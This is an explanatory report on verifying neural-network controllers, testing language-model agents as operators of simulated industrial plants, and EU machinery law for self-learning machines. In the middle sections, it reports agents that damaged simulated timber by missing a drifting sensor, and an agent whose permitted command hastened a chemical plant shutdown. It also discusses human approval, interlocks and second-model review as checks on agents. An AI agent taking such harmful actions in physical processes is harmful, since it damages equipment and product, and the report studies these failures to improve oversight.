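The tools can't prove much more than before, although JuliaReach has recently become faster. The 2025 and 2026 rounds of ARCH-COMP used the same problems and hardware, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the set of solved problems as essentially unchanged. JuliaReach's proof about a double pendulum took 14 minutes in 2026, down from 40 in 2025, while the other tools took about as long as before.

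Changing how a network is trained can help verification more than improving the verification tool. The robot's two networks are the same size, but engineers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times faster than the ordinary one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. A company that wants a proof should therefore consider training its controller on sets of states from the start.

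Better tools and training will probably extend proofs to larger networks and longer periods. NP-completeness makes a tool that is fast on every network very unlikely, but it concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out this progress.

### A correct proof about an inaccurate model

A faster tool does not make the physical equations more accurate, and a detail of the model can change the result. In one of the problems, a network is supposed to move a pendulum into a certain range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the network succeeds if it makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. The developers of immrax, which can only model a network that reacts continuously, found a starting state from which the network misses the target. Both results can be correct because the models differ, but only one can apply to a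 given machine.

A proof can allow for inaccuracy if its maximum size is known. If rain can shift the level in the column example by up to 0.1 centimetres a minute, the estimate from the straight lines settles at 0.4 centimetres instead of shrinking to zero. This is still well within the limit of 2 centimetres.

Tools may interpret an allowance for model error differently. The simple car model, for example, includes a small unknown error in its acceleration. JuliaReach's developers treated this error as constant, so their proof does not cover an error that changes during the drive.

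An effect that the model omits is harder to deal with. With the slow valve from the previous section, the first correction would take effect a minute late, so the level could still be one centimetre off after one minute. This exceeds the calculated limit of 0.75, even though every step of the proof is correct.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) identifies three assumptions behind such proofs: that the system knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, that its designers know what every agent in the model might do, and that they can predict the physical effects. All three are reasonable for a satellite in empty space. In a mine, a water-cart driver who misreads a screen may violate the second, and a rain-soaked road violates the third.

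They recommend checking these assumptions continuously during operation. When reality differs from the model, the software should build a better model and derive new control rules from it. They tried this in a video game and describe the experiments as exploratory. A valve that starts to stick in a chemical plant would be a much harder test, because the software would have to learn about the fault while the plant was running.

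### Requirements that nobody can write as a region

Some requirements that look unsuitable for a proof are only difficult to calculate. The spacecraft must slow down as it approaches its target, to no more than about 0.4 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres and 0.2 at contact. This limit is clear, but it forms a curved boundary in four dimensions, which Sasaki and colleagues blame for the lack of a proof. A better tool may well solve the problem, and JuliaReach already can if the starting speeds are halved.

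Other requirements compare two situations. In CERN's cooling towers, for instance, the network should stay in ventilation mode if all the temperatures rise. This requirement doesn't forbid any single state, but the engineers could still write it as a formula, and three tools found violations.

A better verification tool does not help if nobody can write down the requirement to be proved. A proof about the saw would need to define a region for "hand near blade", which the software would have to recognise in camera images. Fulton and colleagues make the same point about a car approaching a stop sign. The proof treats the sign's position as a known number, but the car has to find the sign in an image. They also note that many goals cannot be expressed in terms of states such as position. The operators at Yokkaichi who nearly stopped the policy were worried about valve movements they had never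 considered, and a movement's unfamiliarity to an experienced operator cannot be defined as a region of temperatures and liquid levels.

Topcu and colleagues regard the lack of clear requirements as a significant bottleneck for verification. They suggest that researchers agree on requirements for new kinds of autonomous systems, much as they share datasets in machine learning. This could save each company from starting from scratch, but a common list would not have contained the many limits that BCOOLER's developers had to work out with people who knew the building.

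### Barrier functions

A barrier function can avoid the build-up of excess over time. It assigns a number B to every state, and engineers have to show that:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state
- B is above 0 in every forbidden state
- the system cannot move from a state where B is at most 0 to one where B is above 0

The system then starts on the safe side and can never leave it. In the column example, B could be |x| − 1, with errors of 2 centimetres or more forbidden. If the error is at most 1 centimetre, the straight lines show that it will be at most 0.75 centimetres one minute later, so B stays below 0. Checking a single minute therefore proves that the level stays safe as long as the equations hold.

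The check can still fail if it is too imprecise. In the less stable column, the straight lines would allow an error of 1.05 centimetres after a minute, although the true error would be at most 0.5. Splitting the set at zero solves this, but a network with many neurons may need many more splits.

For systems with many variables, a suitable function is hard to find by hand. Engineers can train a second network to represent B and use a solver to search for states that violate the conditions. They add any such states to the training data and try again. They do not have to trust the training, because the solver checks the finished function. However, a failed search for a function does not show whether the controller is safe.

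This method avoids a long calculation, but the solver has to handle two networks and every state on the safe side of the barrier, which may be a much larger set than the starting states. The problem is still NP-complete in the worst case. Engineers still need the same physical equations and forbidden region. Barrier functions played only a minor role at ARCH-COMP in 2026, where immrax used one to help calculate the reachable set for the robot with robust training.

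For an industrial plant that runs continuously, barrier functions still seem more promising than following the system step by step. A proof that covers 50 minutes of operation gives little assurance about a column that runs for a year, and extending it to a year would take about 10,000 times as many steps.

### Statistical guarantees

Engineers can also simulate the control loop from many random starting states and count the violations. If N independent runs produce none, the formula used for the saw gives 95% confidence that the probability of a violation per run is at most about 3/N. The number of runs needed for a given bound does not depend on the size of the network, so the method also works for controllers that are far too large for a proof.

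Simulation is also fast. If a computer needs a hundredth of a second to simulate one hour of a column's operation, it can simulate three million hours in a little over eight hours. Engineers can repeat the simulation after every retraining. They would have to repeat a proof too, since a proof applies only to one exact version of the network.

Fulton and colleagues consider a purely statistical approach unworkable because it requires an unrealistic amount of evidence and even a slight modification means starting again. This objection is strong for evidence collected on real roads or in real plants and much weaker for evidence from simulations, but simulations rely on the same physical model as a proof does.

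More importantly, a proof covers every starting state in the set, however unlikely, while random runs may miss a small dangerous region. The aeroplane problem has six uncertain starting values. If a controller failed only when all six were in the top tenth of their ranges, one random run in a million would reveal the fault. Random runs find common faults much more easily, and CORA simulates some before it attempts a proof.

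A failure probability estimated from simulations depends on how often each condition is simulated, so engineers who simulate heavy rain too rarely will calculate too low a probability. A proof avoids this problem because it covers any disturbance within the stated limits.

Statistical evidence is most useful where an occasional failure is acceptable. Engineers at Yokkaichi, for example, could simulate several years of operation and count how often the policy triggers an interlock. If this happens once a month, a few simulated years are enough to see it clearly.

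## Language-model agents running a simulated timber kiln

The proof tools at ARCH-COMP worked on networks with at most a thousand neurons. Large language models have billions of adjustable values and produce text instead of valve settings, so such tools are far from being able to handle them. Engineers are nevertheless testing them as plant operators. In a Swedish trial that became public in November 2026, language models damaged the timber in a simulated sawmill by overlooking a failing sensor.

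### The trial at RISE

A sawmill dries boards in a kiln by blowing warm air through the stacks. RISE, the Swedish research institute that ran the trial, also offers kiln simulation software. RISE says that drying uses more energy than any other step at a sawmill and that small changes in the settings can greatly affect the result. For example, a board may crack if its surface dries and shrinks much faster than its core.

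RISE put AI agents in charge of the simulated kiln. An agent is a language model connected by software to tools, such as functions that read a sensor or change a temperature. The model receives instructions and data as text, writes a request to use a tool, receives the result and continues. According to the Swedish news site etn.se, the agents monitored the kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within set limits. A moisture sensor's readings then gradually became wrong. None of the models identified the fault, and the wrong readings led to damaged timber without any alarm going off.

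The news report doesn't name the models or their tools, or give the number of runs or any scores for other faults. If RISE tested five models once each, and each had a 10% chance of finding the fault, all five would miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a 50% chance each, that would fall to 3%. The result suggests that such agents don't reliably find a drifting sensor, though they might find one occasionally.

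The report also doesn't compare the agents with a human operator or a conventional fault detector. If the moisture sensor was the only source of information about the wood, a person at the same screen would have failed too. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, seems to favour this explanation. He says an agent's tools determine how good and how dangerous it is, because they limit what it can see and do.

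A simulation contains only the evidence its programmer put in. At a real sawmill, a worker might see the first cracked boards, but the kiln might also develop faults that the simulation leaves out. One simulated kiln cannot show which of these differences matters more, or how often real sensors drift far enough to spoil a batch.

RISE is now working on ways to label sensor data with what the sensor measures, where it sits, which unit it uses and which values are plausible. A temperature of 50 degrees is normal in a kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. The work is part of the OTTO project, which runs until April 2029 with 11.82 million kronor from the Swedish innovation agency, according to Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026). Plausible ranges would expose a reading of 300% moisture, but a slowly drifting sensor can stay within its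 range for weeks.

### What an agent is free to do

The policy at Yokkaichi could move only two valves, because its output was two numbers. A language model can output any text, so what it can control depends on which of its requests the surrounding software carries out.

A better-documented experiment from Imperial College London shows how engineers can define this freedom. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let agents respond to faults in a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. An agent could change the targets of eight control loops within fixed ranges, change the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It could combine up to three commands. Even if each of the eight targets could take only ten values, there would be 56,000 ways to change three of them at once.

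Engineers can check the program that enforces such a list much as CERN checked its door logic. If the program rejects every command outside the list, it does so regardless of what text the model produces. Vyas and Mercangöz also gave the agents no access to the plant's interlocks.

A permitted command can still do harm. In one run, liquid was leaking from a drum that collects condensed product at the top of the column. The agent lowered the drum's target level, so the control loop drew off even more liquid. The simulated plant shut down in minute 23, compared with minute 46 when no agent intervened.

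The instructions are another source of uncertainty. "Dry the timber quickly without damaging it" doesn't specify how much cracking counts as damage or how much longer drying may take to avoid it. Designers of a reinforcement-learning reward must at least put a number on this trade-off, though they may choose the wrong one.

A language model can also produce different plans from the same input. It generates its answer piece by piece, calculating a probability for each possible next piece. If the software picks among them at random, the same readings may produce "lower the temperature" in one run and "wait" in the next. Always choosing the most probable piece, as Vyas and Mercangöz did for three of their four models, removes most of this variation, although rewording the instructions may still change the plan. A single successful run is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for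 a controller that always gives the same answer to the same readings.

### How a small error becomes a bad decision

An example with invented numbers shows how a sensor error can lead to a harmful action. Suppose a kiln should reduce the moisture in a batch from 30% to 12% of the wood's dry weight in three days. The sensor overstates the moisture by an additional 0.05 percentage points each hour. After a few hours, the batch appears to be slightly behind schedule. The agent concludes that the wood is drying too slowly and requests warmer air, which is well within its limits. The reading returns to the planned value, which seems to confirm the diagnosis.

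If the agent keeps making such corrections, the batch develops as follows:

| Hour | Planned moisture | Sensor reading | Actual moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 24 | 24% | 24% | 22.8% |
| 48 | 18% | 18% | 15.6% |
| 72 | 12% | 12% | 8.4% |

The wood dries 20% faster than planned and ends up much too dry, but the moisture reading follows the plan exactly, so an alarm on that reading would not go off. A conventional PID controller would make the same mistake, so the language model is not the cause. The reason to put an agent above the controller is that it might detect this kind of error, which the controller cannot.

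Some designs would not help here. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes an agent that monitors machines that process material on rolls. The agent compares a machine's performance with a baseline and uses a language model to identify possible causes, including sensor drift, only if the difference exceeds two standard deviations. If the kiln's performance were measured only by the moisture reading, this comparison would find no difference, and the agent would never look for a cause.

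### Weighing the water

Engineers can detect the drift with a mass balance, because water that leaves the wood has to leave the kiln. Suppose the batch contains 10,000 kilograms of dry wood. According to the sensor, its moisture fell from 30% to 24% on the first day, so the wood lost 600 kilograms of water. The air provides a second estimate:

water removed = airflow × (water in outgoing air − water in incoming air)

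If 1,000 kilograms of air pass through the kiln every hour, and each kilogram enters with 10 grams of water and leaves with 40, the air removes 30 kilograms of water per hour, or 720 a day. This is 20% more than the sensor indicates. If the balance is accurate to within 10%, the two figures cannot both be right, and a simple program can raise an alarm after one day. If air leaking through the doors makes the balance accurate only to within 25%, this check will not detect the drift.

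The mass balance does not show which instrument is wrong. A heat balance can help, because evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules. Removing 720 kilograms therefore takes about 480 kilowatt-hours, compared with 400 for 600 kilograms. This estimate is rougher, because engineers would have to subtract the heat that warms the air and escapes through the walls. But if both balances give about 720 kilograms, the moisture sensor is probably wrong. Staff could confirm this by weighing a sample board.

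Vyas and Mercangöz used a statistical version of the same idea. Their monitor learned from 3,040 samples of normal operation how 34 measurements and the outputs of the eight controllers usually vary together. When a pressure sensor suddenly read 1.2 bar too low, its reading no longer fitted the others, and the monitor confirmed a fault within a minute. Including the controller outputs is a good idea for the kiln too, because the heating would be working harder than usual even while the moisture reading looked perfect.

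But slow errors are harder to detect than sudden ones. The monitor took 8.5 minutes to confirm a fault in a valve that lost capacity gradually. Drift over months is harder still, because the normal state also changes as pumps wear and seasons pass. *Onnes* (2026), which tests language models on simulated faults in the refrigerators that cool quantum computers, leaves open how to adapt to such drift.

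Language models diagnosed faults fairly well when given the monitor's results. In 20 scenarios, some with several faults, GPT-5 nano ranked a real fault first in 15 and the larger GPT-5 mini did so in 18, compared with 14 for a program with fixed rules. All three included a real fault among their top three suggestions in every scenario. They chose from a catalogue of known faults that included the pressure sensor's error, which is easier than working out unaided that a sensor might be giving false readings. These results make it more plausible, but don't prove, that the agents at RISE lacked suitable tools.

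More information is not always enough either. In six scenarios that had previously gone badly, Vyas and Mercangöz gave agents an operating manual, descriptions of the process and extra details about the control loops, but the results did not improve consistently. In several trials, the models kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining, even though they had the relevant data. Six scenarios chosen for their difficulty are weak evidence about the average case, but RISE should not assume that better descriptions of its sensors will solve the problem.

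### Agents that kept the plant running

Language models have also had some success in controlling simulated plants. At Imperial College, Vyas and Mercangöz tested four models with five ways of checking an action before the plant carried it out. Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended with a plant stop. GPT-5 nano appears twice in the table because they first let it make a new decision every five minutes during a fault, and later only when something new happened.

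| Check before the action | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the list of permitted commands | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same language model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation of the action | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
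| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

*Plant stops in 20 scenarios, one run each*

Every combination did better than no agent, but that is a low standard. In eight of the scenarios, starting a spare pump was at least part of the remedy, and a simple automatic switch could have done that. The experiment included neither such a switch nor a human operator, so it doesn't show that an agent is the best way to respond.

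Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops may also be due to chance. The clearest pattern is in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which stopped the plant 13 times without a check and seven times with the fixed rules. The rules required the agent to cite evidence and follow a procedure, which may have helped it choose a sensible command as well as blocking bad ones.

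Review by a second language model increased the stops in two of the five columns. *Onnes* suggests this is likely because a language model that supervises another can share its blind spots. It recommends fixed interlocks that read the measurements directly, with the language model used only to explain why an interlock blocked an action.

The simulated clock was paused while the agents worked, which helped the slower ones considerably. The average time per decision ranged from 8 seconds to almost seven minutes, depending on the model and the check. When one of the pumps failed and nobody reacted, the plant stopped about seven minutes later, so a slow agent's remedy would have come too late in a real plant.

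In four scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and an analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. The best response in these scenarios may be to call for help or shut the plant down in a controlled way. Counting every stop as a failure could push developers towards agents that keep a plant running when stopping it would be wiser.

Other experiments limit the language model's role more strictly. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), agents plan how a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor should recover from faults. Software checks each plan against interlocks and operating limits and tests it in a simulation. If no plan passes in time, a safety system takes over. This resembles the Simplex design described earlier, except that the checks depend on a much larger model of the plant.

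*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses language models to choose the weights of a PID controller. Depending on the language model, this succeeded for 75% to 89% of 100 simpler simulated processes and 77% to 79% of 100 more complicated ones. According to the paper, these results do not show that the method is ready for real plants, because the tests left out measurement noise, valve limits and errors in the process model. The approach is still attractive because engineers can examine the weights before using them, and the PID formula then runs the process without the language model.

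Tests on physical equipment are rarer and smaller. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes agents that regulate two heaters on a laboratory device while a fan cools one of them. The commands come from a model on OpenAI's servers, so control depends on an internet connection, and a bench heater can tolerate an interruption much better than a reactor can.

### Advising, asking and acting alone

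Industrial companies mostly give language models less authority than these experiments do. *Agentic workflows for simulation driven decision support* (Joseph, Skjetne and Vachaparambil, 2025), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes an assistant that lets process experts use complicated simulations in ordinary language. The experts still decide what to do, so a wrong answer can mislead them but can't operate equipment directly.

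An agent that only advises can still have a lot of influence if it decides what people see. Food Agility's *AI powered manufacturing pilot delivers early win* describes a pilot at a food factory in Kilcoy, Australia, where software detects so many anomalies that staff could start ignoring them. An agent sorts the anomalies and decides which ones need human oversight. This may well help staff concentrate on serious problems, but if the agent dismisses the first sign of a drifting sensor, staff won't see it and so can't disagree.

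The next step is to let an agent act after a person approves. The Finnish news site etn.fi reports on a survey of industrial networks by the IT company Advania. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, says operators first want to know what the AI proposes to do, why, and what the risks are. Then they make the change themselves or let the AI make it. Lindfors knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the network without human approval.

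He would widen the AI's authority gradually, starting with tasks whose consequences people can contain, and would have it present a plan for undoing each change before making it. Such a plan is sensible for a network, where a technician can often restore the old settings, but restoring a kiln's old temperature does not repair a cracked board. Controlling a physical process therefore requires more evidence before each action, because the effects may be irreversible.

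The American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries also call for human oversight in their December 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. They call for fail-safe mechanisms too, in case the AI goes wrong. For a fault like the one at RISE, these mechanisms matter at least as much as oversight.

### When the operator sees the same wrong reading

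An operator who approves the kiln agent's requests sees a batch slightly behind schedule and a modest proposal to warm the air. The proposal is reasonable if the reading is right. The agent's explanation may make the proposal more convincing, since it consistently describes a kiln that dries too slowly. Even a careful operator would probably approve every request that leads to the damaged timber.

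Operator approval works better against errors in reasoning than against errors caused by faulty sensors. Suppose an agent makes ten wrong requests in a month, six because it misunderstands the process and four because a sensor has drifted. An attentive operator rejects five of the six reasoning errors but none of the sensor errors, so five wrong actions remain. According to Lindfors, some critical sites require a second expert to check each change. If that expert is equally attentive and sees the same screen, slightly more than four wrong actions remain on average. Adding more experts cannot bring the total below four unless at least one of them checks information that isn't on that screen.

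The automatic checks at Imperial College would be vulnerable to this too. The fixed rules require an agent to cite evidence from a trusted record of the plant's measurements. That record can be used to show that nobody has altered a reading, but the reading could still be wrong if the sensor was faulty. The 30-minute simulations started from the true state of the simulated plant, and the interlocks also used true values. In a real plant, both would need their own sensors, and a simulation that started from the wrong moisture value would predict a healthy batch.

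A human operator can restore some safety by using other evidence. An experienced operator may know that pine of this thickness usually dries faster, or may weigh a board. The approval screen can encourage this by showing independent estimates side by side. After the first day in the example, it would show 24% moisture from the sensor and 22.8% from the mass balance. The difference would give the operator a reason to hesitate, which the sensor reading alone would not.

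However, an operator would tire of comparing such numbers for every small change. An agent that adjusts the kiln every five minutes would make 288 requests a day, and the operator would soon approve them out of habit. Adomaitis and Janson, RISE researchers who write about AI agents in general, argue that people should be able to step in at the right level and time without having to approve every tiny step.

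For the kiln, this could mean that an operator approves the drying schedule and temperature limits for each batch, and the agent makes small corrections within them. A separate program compares the sensor reading with the mass balance every hour. If they differ by more than the mass balance's usual error, the program withdraws the agent's permission to speed up drying, switches to a gentler fixed schedule and prompts the operator to weigh a board.

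## European machinery law on self-changing behaviour

RISE's agents could spoil timber without consequences because the kiln was simulated. A company must assess the risks of a real machine before selling it in the European Union, and new rules extend this duty to the ways the machine may change its own behaviour after the sale.

The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. In August 2026, after the latest amendment, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, still gave this date.

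The regulation defines risk much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does. The manufacturer therefore has to work out whether unpredictable behaviour could hurt somebody, but such behaviour is not illegal in itself.

### Two terms without a definition

Several of the regulation's requirements apply only to machines whose behaviour or logic is "fully or partially self-evolving" and which can work with "varying levels of autonomy". The regulation's main list of 38 definitions includes neither phrase.

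In plain language, a machine's behaviour is self-evolving if the machine changes it through its own learning. For example, a cart might learn shorter routes from records of its trips. "Partially" suggests that the behaviour of some parts may change while that of others, such as the brakes, stays the same.

The regulation has no scale for levels of autonomy either. It defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without permanent interaction by an operator. A robot that follows a painted line and stops for obstacles would meet this definition, although it makes no choices and most engineers would call it automated rather than autonomous.

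### What a learning machine must be able to do

Every manufacturer must determine the limits of a machine's use, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and reduce them. For a self-evolving machine, the assessment must also cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, though the manufacturer does not have to predict every future action.

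The control system of such a machine must not make it act outside its "defined task and movement space". Engineers can enforce the movement limit with a simple, verifiable program that rejects any destination outside a map. The limits of the task are harder to define. For example, if a robot's task is to carry crates, it is unclear whether that includes pushing an empty pallet out of the way.

The machine must also be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European association of farm-machinery makers, interprets this as a duty to store data on every decision. A camera system that checks 30 images per second makes almost a billion decisions in a year of continuous operation. Storing only the results would take little space, but a list of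 "no person" entries cannot show whether somebody was standing in front of the camera. The regulation does not specify whether the images must also be kept.

Authorities may request these records only to check whether the machine meets the regulation's requirements. A separate log must show, for five years after each upload, which versions of the safety software the machine has received.

It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it remains safe. For a robot, this could mean stopping it, lowering its speed limit or restoring an older version of its software. Restoring an older version works well after a bad update, but not when a change in the factory makes both versions unsafe.

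One requirement for all control systems bars changes to settings or rules, even during a learning phase, where these "could lead to hazardous situations". This plausibly means that manufacturers must block changes that their risk assessment identifies as dangerous, such as a higher speed limit. A literal reading would go further and ban most learned safety functions that keep changing, because nobody can show that retraining a large neural network could never lead to a hazardous situation. That reading is less plausible because the same regulation provides a procedure for approving such functions, which would be pointless under a ban.

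### When an outside body has to check

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves and then attach the CE mark, which declares that a product meets European requirements. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. For products in Part A of this list, manufacturers must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. It also includes machines with such a system built in, but then the notified body has to assess only that system.

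Products belong in Part A if they present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition. Two of these conditions fit learned safety functions well. One is a lack of harmonised standards, which are European standards that manufacturers can follow to demonstrate compliance. The other is uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risks. The European Commission can move categories between the parts of the list, so learned safety functions could be moved out of Part A once good standards exist.

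A learning component belongs on this list only if it performs a safety function, and the European Union counts only functions that serve a protective measure. A learned system that stops a robot to protect people clearly qualifies. A learned route planner usually does not, but it would if the manufacturer relied on it, instead of a fence or a scanner, to keep the robot away from people.

### A robot with a new route planner every month

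Suppose a company sells a robot that carries crates through a factory at up to 1.5 metres per second. A laser scanner detects people up to 3 metres ahead, and a conventional program then applies the brakes. If detecting a person and applying the brakes takes 0.3 seconds, and the robot then slows at 1 metre per second squared, it stops within 1.6 metres.

Every month, the software trains a new route planner on the previous month's trips and installs it automatically. The planner chooses the route but cannot change the speed limit, the scanner or the braking program.

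The robot makes 200 trips a day. At first, it passes a packing bench on 50 of them, and on one pass in five somebody steps out and the robot has to brake. After retraining, the planner uses the aisle with the bench on every trip, so the robot has to brake for people 40 times a day instead of ten. If the braking system fails once in 100,000 demands, the expected time between failures drops from 27 years to less than seven, even though the new planner works as intended and the brakes are as reliable as before.

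The manufacturer can assess this before the sale, without predicting which routes the planner will learn, by assuming that the robot takes the most dangerous permitted route on every trip. CERN's engineers similarly let every sensor reading take any value. If 40 stops a day are too many, the manufacturer can put a barrier in front of the bench, lower the robot's speed there, or use a fixed program to limit how often the robot may pass.

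The assessment also has to cover several other points:

- **Other machines.** If several robots work together as a single system, the manufacturer must consider the risks from their interaction. Each planner may learn that the same aisle is fastest, for example.
- **People nearby.** The robot must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk requires it.
- **Remote supervision.** A supervisor may only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position. The robot must perform its safety functions by itself even while it follows these orders.
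- **Lost connections.** The robot must not start unexpectedly when its network fails or returns. European law does not apply to Australian mines, but this rule addresses the kind of restart that endangered workers there.
- **Information for workers.** Where relevant, the robot must communicate what it is going to do and why. A light on the floor could show its next turn, which matters more when its habits may change every month.

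The instructions must describe the areas where the robot is meant to travel and work. If a later planner could send it into a yard with steep ramps, the manufacturer must either assess the yard before the sale or keep the robot out of it.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment, unless they are a private user modifying their own machine. A modification is substantial only if it happens after the machine is sold or first used, the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either further guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

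| Change to the robot | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within the limits assessed before the sale | No | The manufacturer planned it |
| The owner installs another company's planner, with the same speed and protection | Probably not | No further protection is necessary |
| The owner raises the top speed to 2.5 metres per second | Yes | The robot now needs 3.9 metres to stop, so it needs a scanner with a longer range and new braking logic |
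| The owner adds a tall mast that could tip the robot over | Yes | The robot needs additional measures for stability |

*Applied to the invented robot, assuming that the manufacturer did not plan the owner's changes*

The retrained planner that prefers the bench increases the risk fourfold, but the change is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned the retraining. The assessment before the sale is therefore especially important. A manufacturer might write only that "the planner may change over time" and treat every later version as planned. The regulation does not specify how detailed the plan must be, but one this vague could hardly support the required assessment of foreseeable hazards.

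The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties as soon as they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who installs a different planner in a robot before delivery may therefore take on these duties, even though a factory that installs the same planner later might not.

### Which evidence needs renewing

The regulation does not list tests that manufacturers must repeat after each planned update to the planner. However, they must correct, withdraw or recall a machine if they have reason to believe that it does not meet the requirements. To judge whether it does, they need some evidence about each new version.

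The manufacturer can collect this evidence quickly for the planner. With ten stops a day, the robot makes about 70 a week, and chance alone would rarely move this number by more than about 17. A trial week with 140 stops would therefore show that the new planner needs the brakes more often, long before anybody could measure how often the brakes fail. The manufacturer can set a limit in advance and reject any planner that exceeds it. A limit on stops does not help if the new routes pass glass doors that the scanner cannot detect, so the manufacturer also has to check whether the evidence about the stop function still applies on those routes.

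Evidence about a learned stop function is much harder to renew, because retraining weakens the earlier test results, as it did for the saw. If the manufacturer chose a type examination, in which a notified body examines the design and a sample, the certificate lasts for at most five years. The manufacturer must report every modification that may affect compliance and get additional approval for each one. Monthly retraining could therefore require about 60 approvals before the certificate expires.

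Full quality assurance may suit such a manufacturer better. The notified body then approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for design, testing and production, and the manufacturer must report intended changes to that system. The approved system could include a retraining procedure. But a good procedure can still produce a bad model, so this route depends heavily on the tests each version has to pass.

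### Sorting AI by what depends on it

The regulation separates safety functions from other functions but gives little help with the many learned components that affect safety indirectly. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, *Functional safety and AI systems*, whose draft Egawa and Mariani presented, makes finer distinctions. It sorts AI by how a safety-related system uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
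|---|---|
| A1 | Works within the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works within the system but cannot make its decisions, for example because it only supports diagnosis |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the system but does not run in it; B1 if the resulting function can decide automatically, B2 if not |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly |
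| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because engineers have separated the two sufficiently |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. These standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the necessary assurance. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III.

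Applied to the robot, the two scales give roughly this result:

| Component | Usage level | Technology class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen planner | C | II | It affects how often the robot has to brake, but testers can examine one fixed version |
| Planner with monthly retraining | C | II with adequate tests before each installation, otherwise III | Each version may choose different routes |
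| Learned stop function | A1 | III for recognising people in any situation, perhaps II within narrow limits | A missed person can directly lead to an injury |

The planner would move to level D if a fence and interlocks kept people out of the robot's entire area and the planner could not affect these protections. The classes are matters of judgement, and another engineer might put the frozen planner in class I if it were very small and easy to check. The table still shows that freezing a model changes only some of the difficulty, since a frozen stop function is at level A1 while a planner that changes every month is at level C.

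TR 5469 is informative and sets no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. All three were unfinished in 2025, so a manufacturer should check for final versions before relying on them. Authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers, but even a final version of TS 22440 would not by itself give a manufacturer this advantage.

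### How the Omnibus changed the relation to the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets strict rules for high-risk systems, including some that perform safety functions in products. A stop function based on machine learning could therefore have come under two sets of technical requirements, one for machines and one for AI.

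In July 2026, the European Union changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

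The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring could matter most for a robot that keeps learning, because it would give the manufacturer a reason to collect data on the stops at the packing bench.

Industry had asked for this kind of change. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that AI requirements for regulated products such as machinery should be applied through the laws for those sectors. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to get this treatment.

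In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, called on lawmakers to reject the deal as a rollback of safeguards and criticised the move towards sectoral rules. EUROGIP is more neutral. It says the legislators intended to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. This seems right, because one assessment can protect workers as well as two if it covers the same points, and nobody can check whether it does until the Commission has published its text.

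The Machinery Regulation's existing requirements apply from January 2027, and for about 18 months they may apply to learned safety functions without the additional AI requirements. During this time, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act, where they exist, to show that their high-risk systems comply.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

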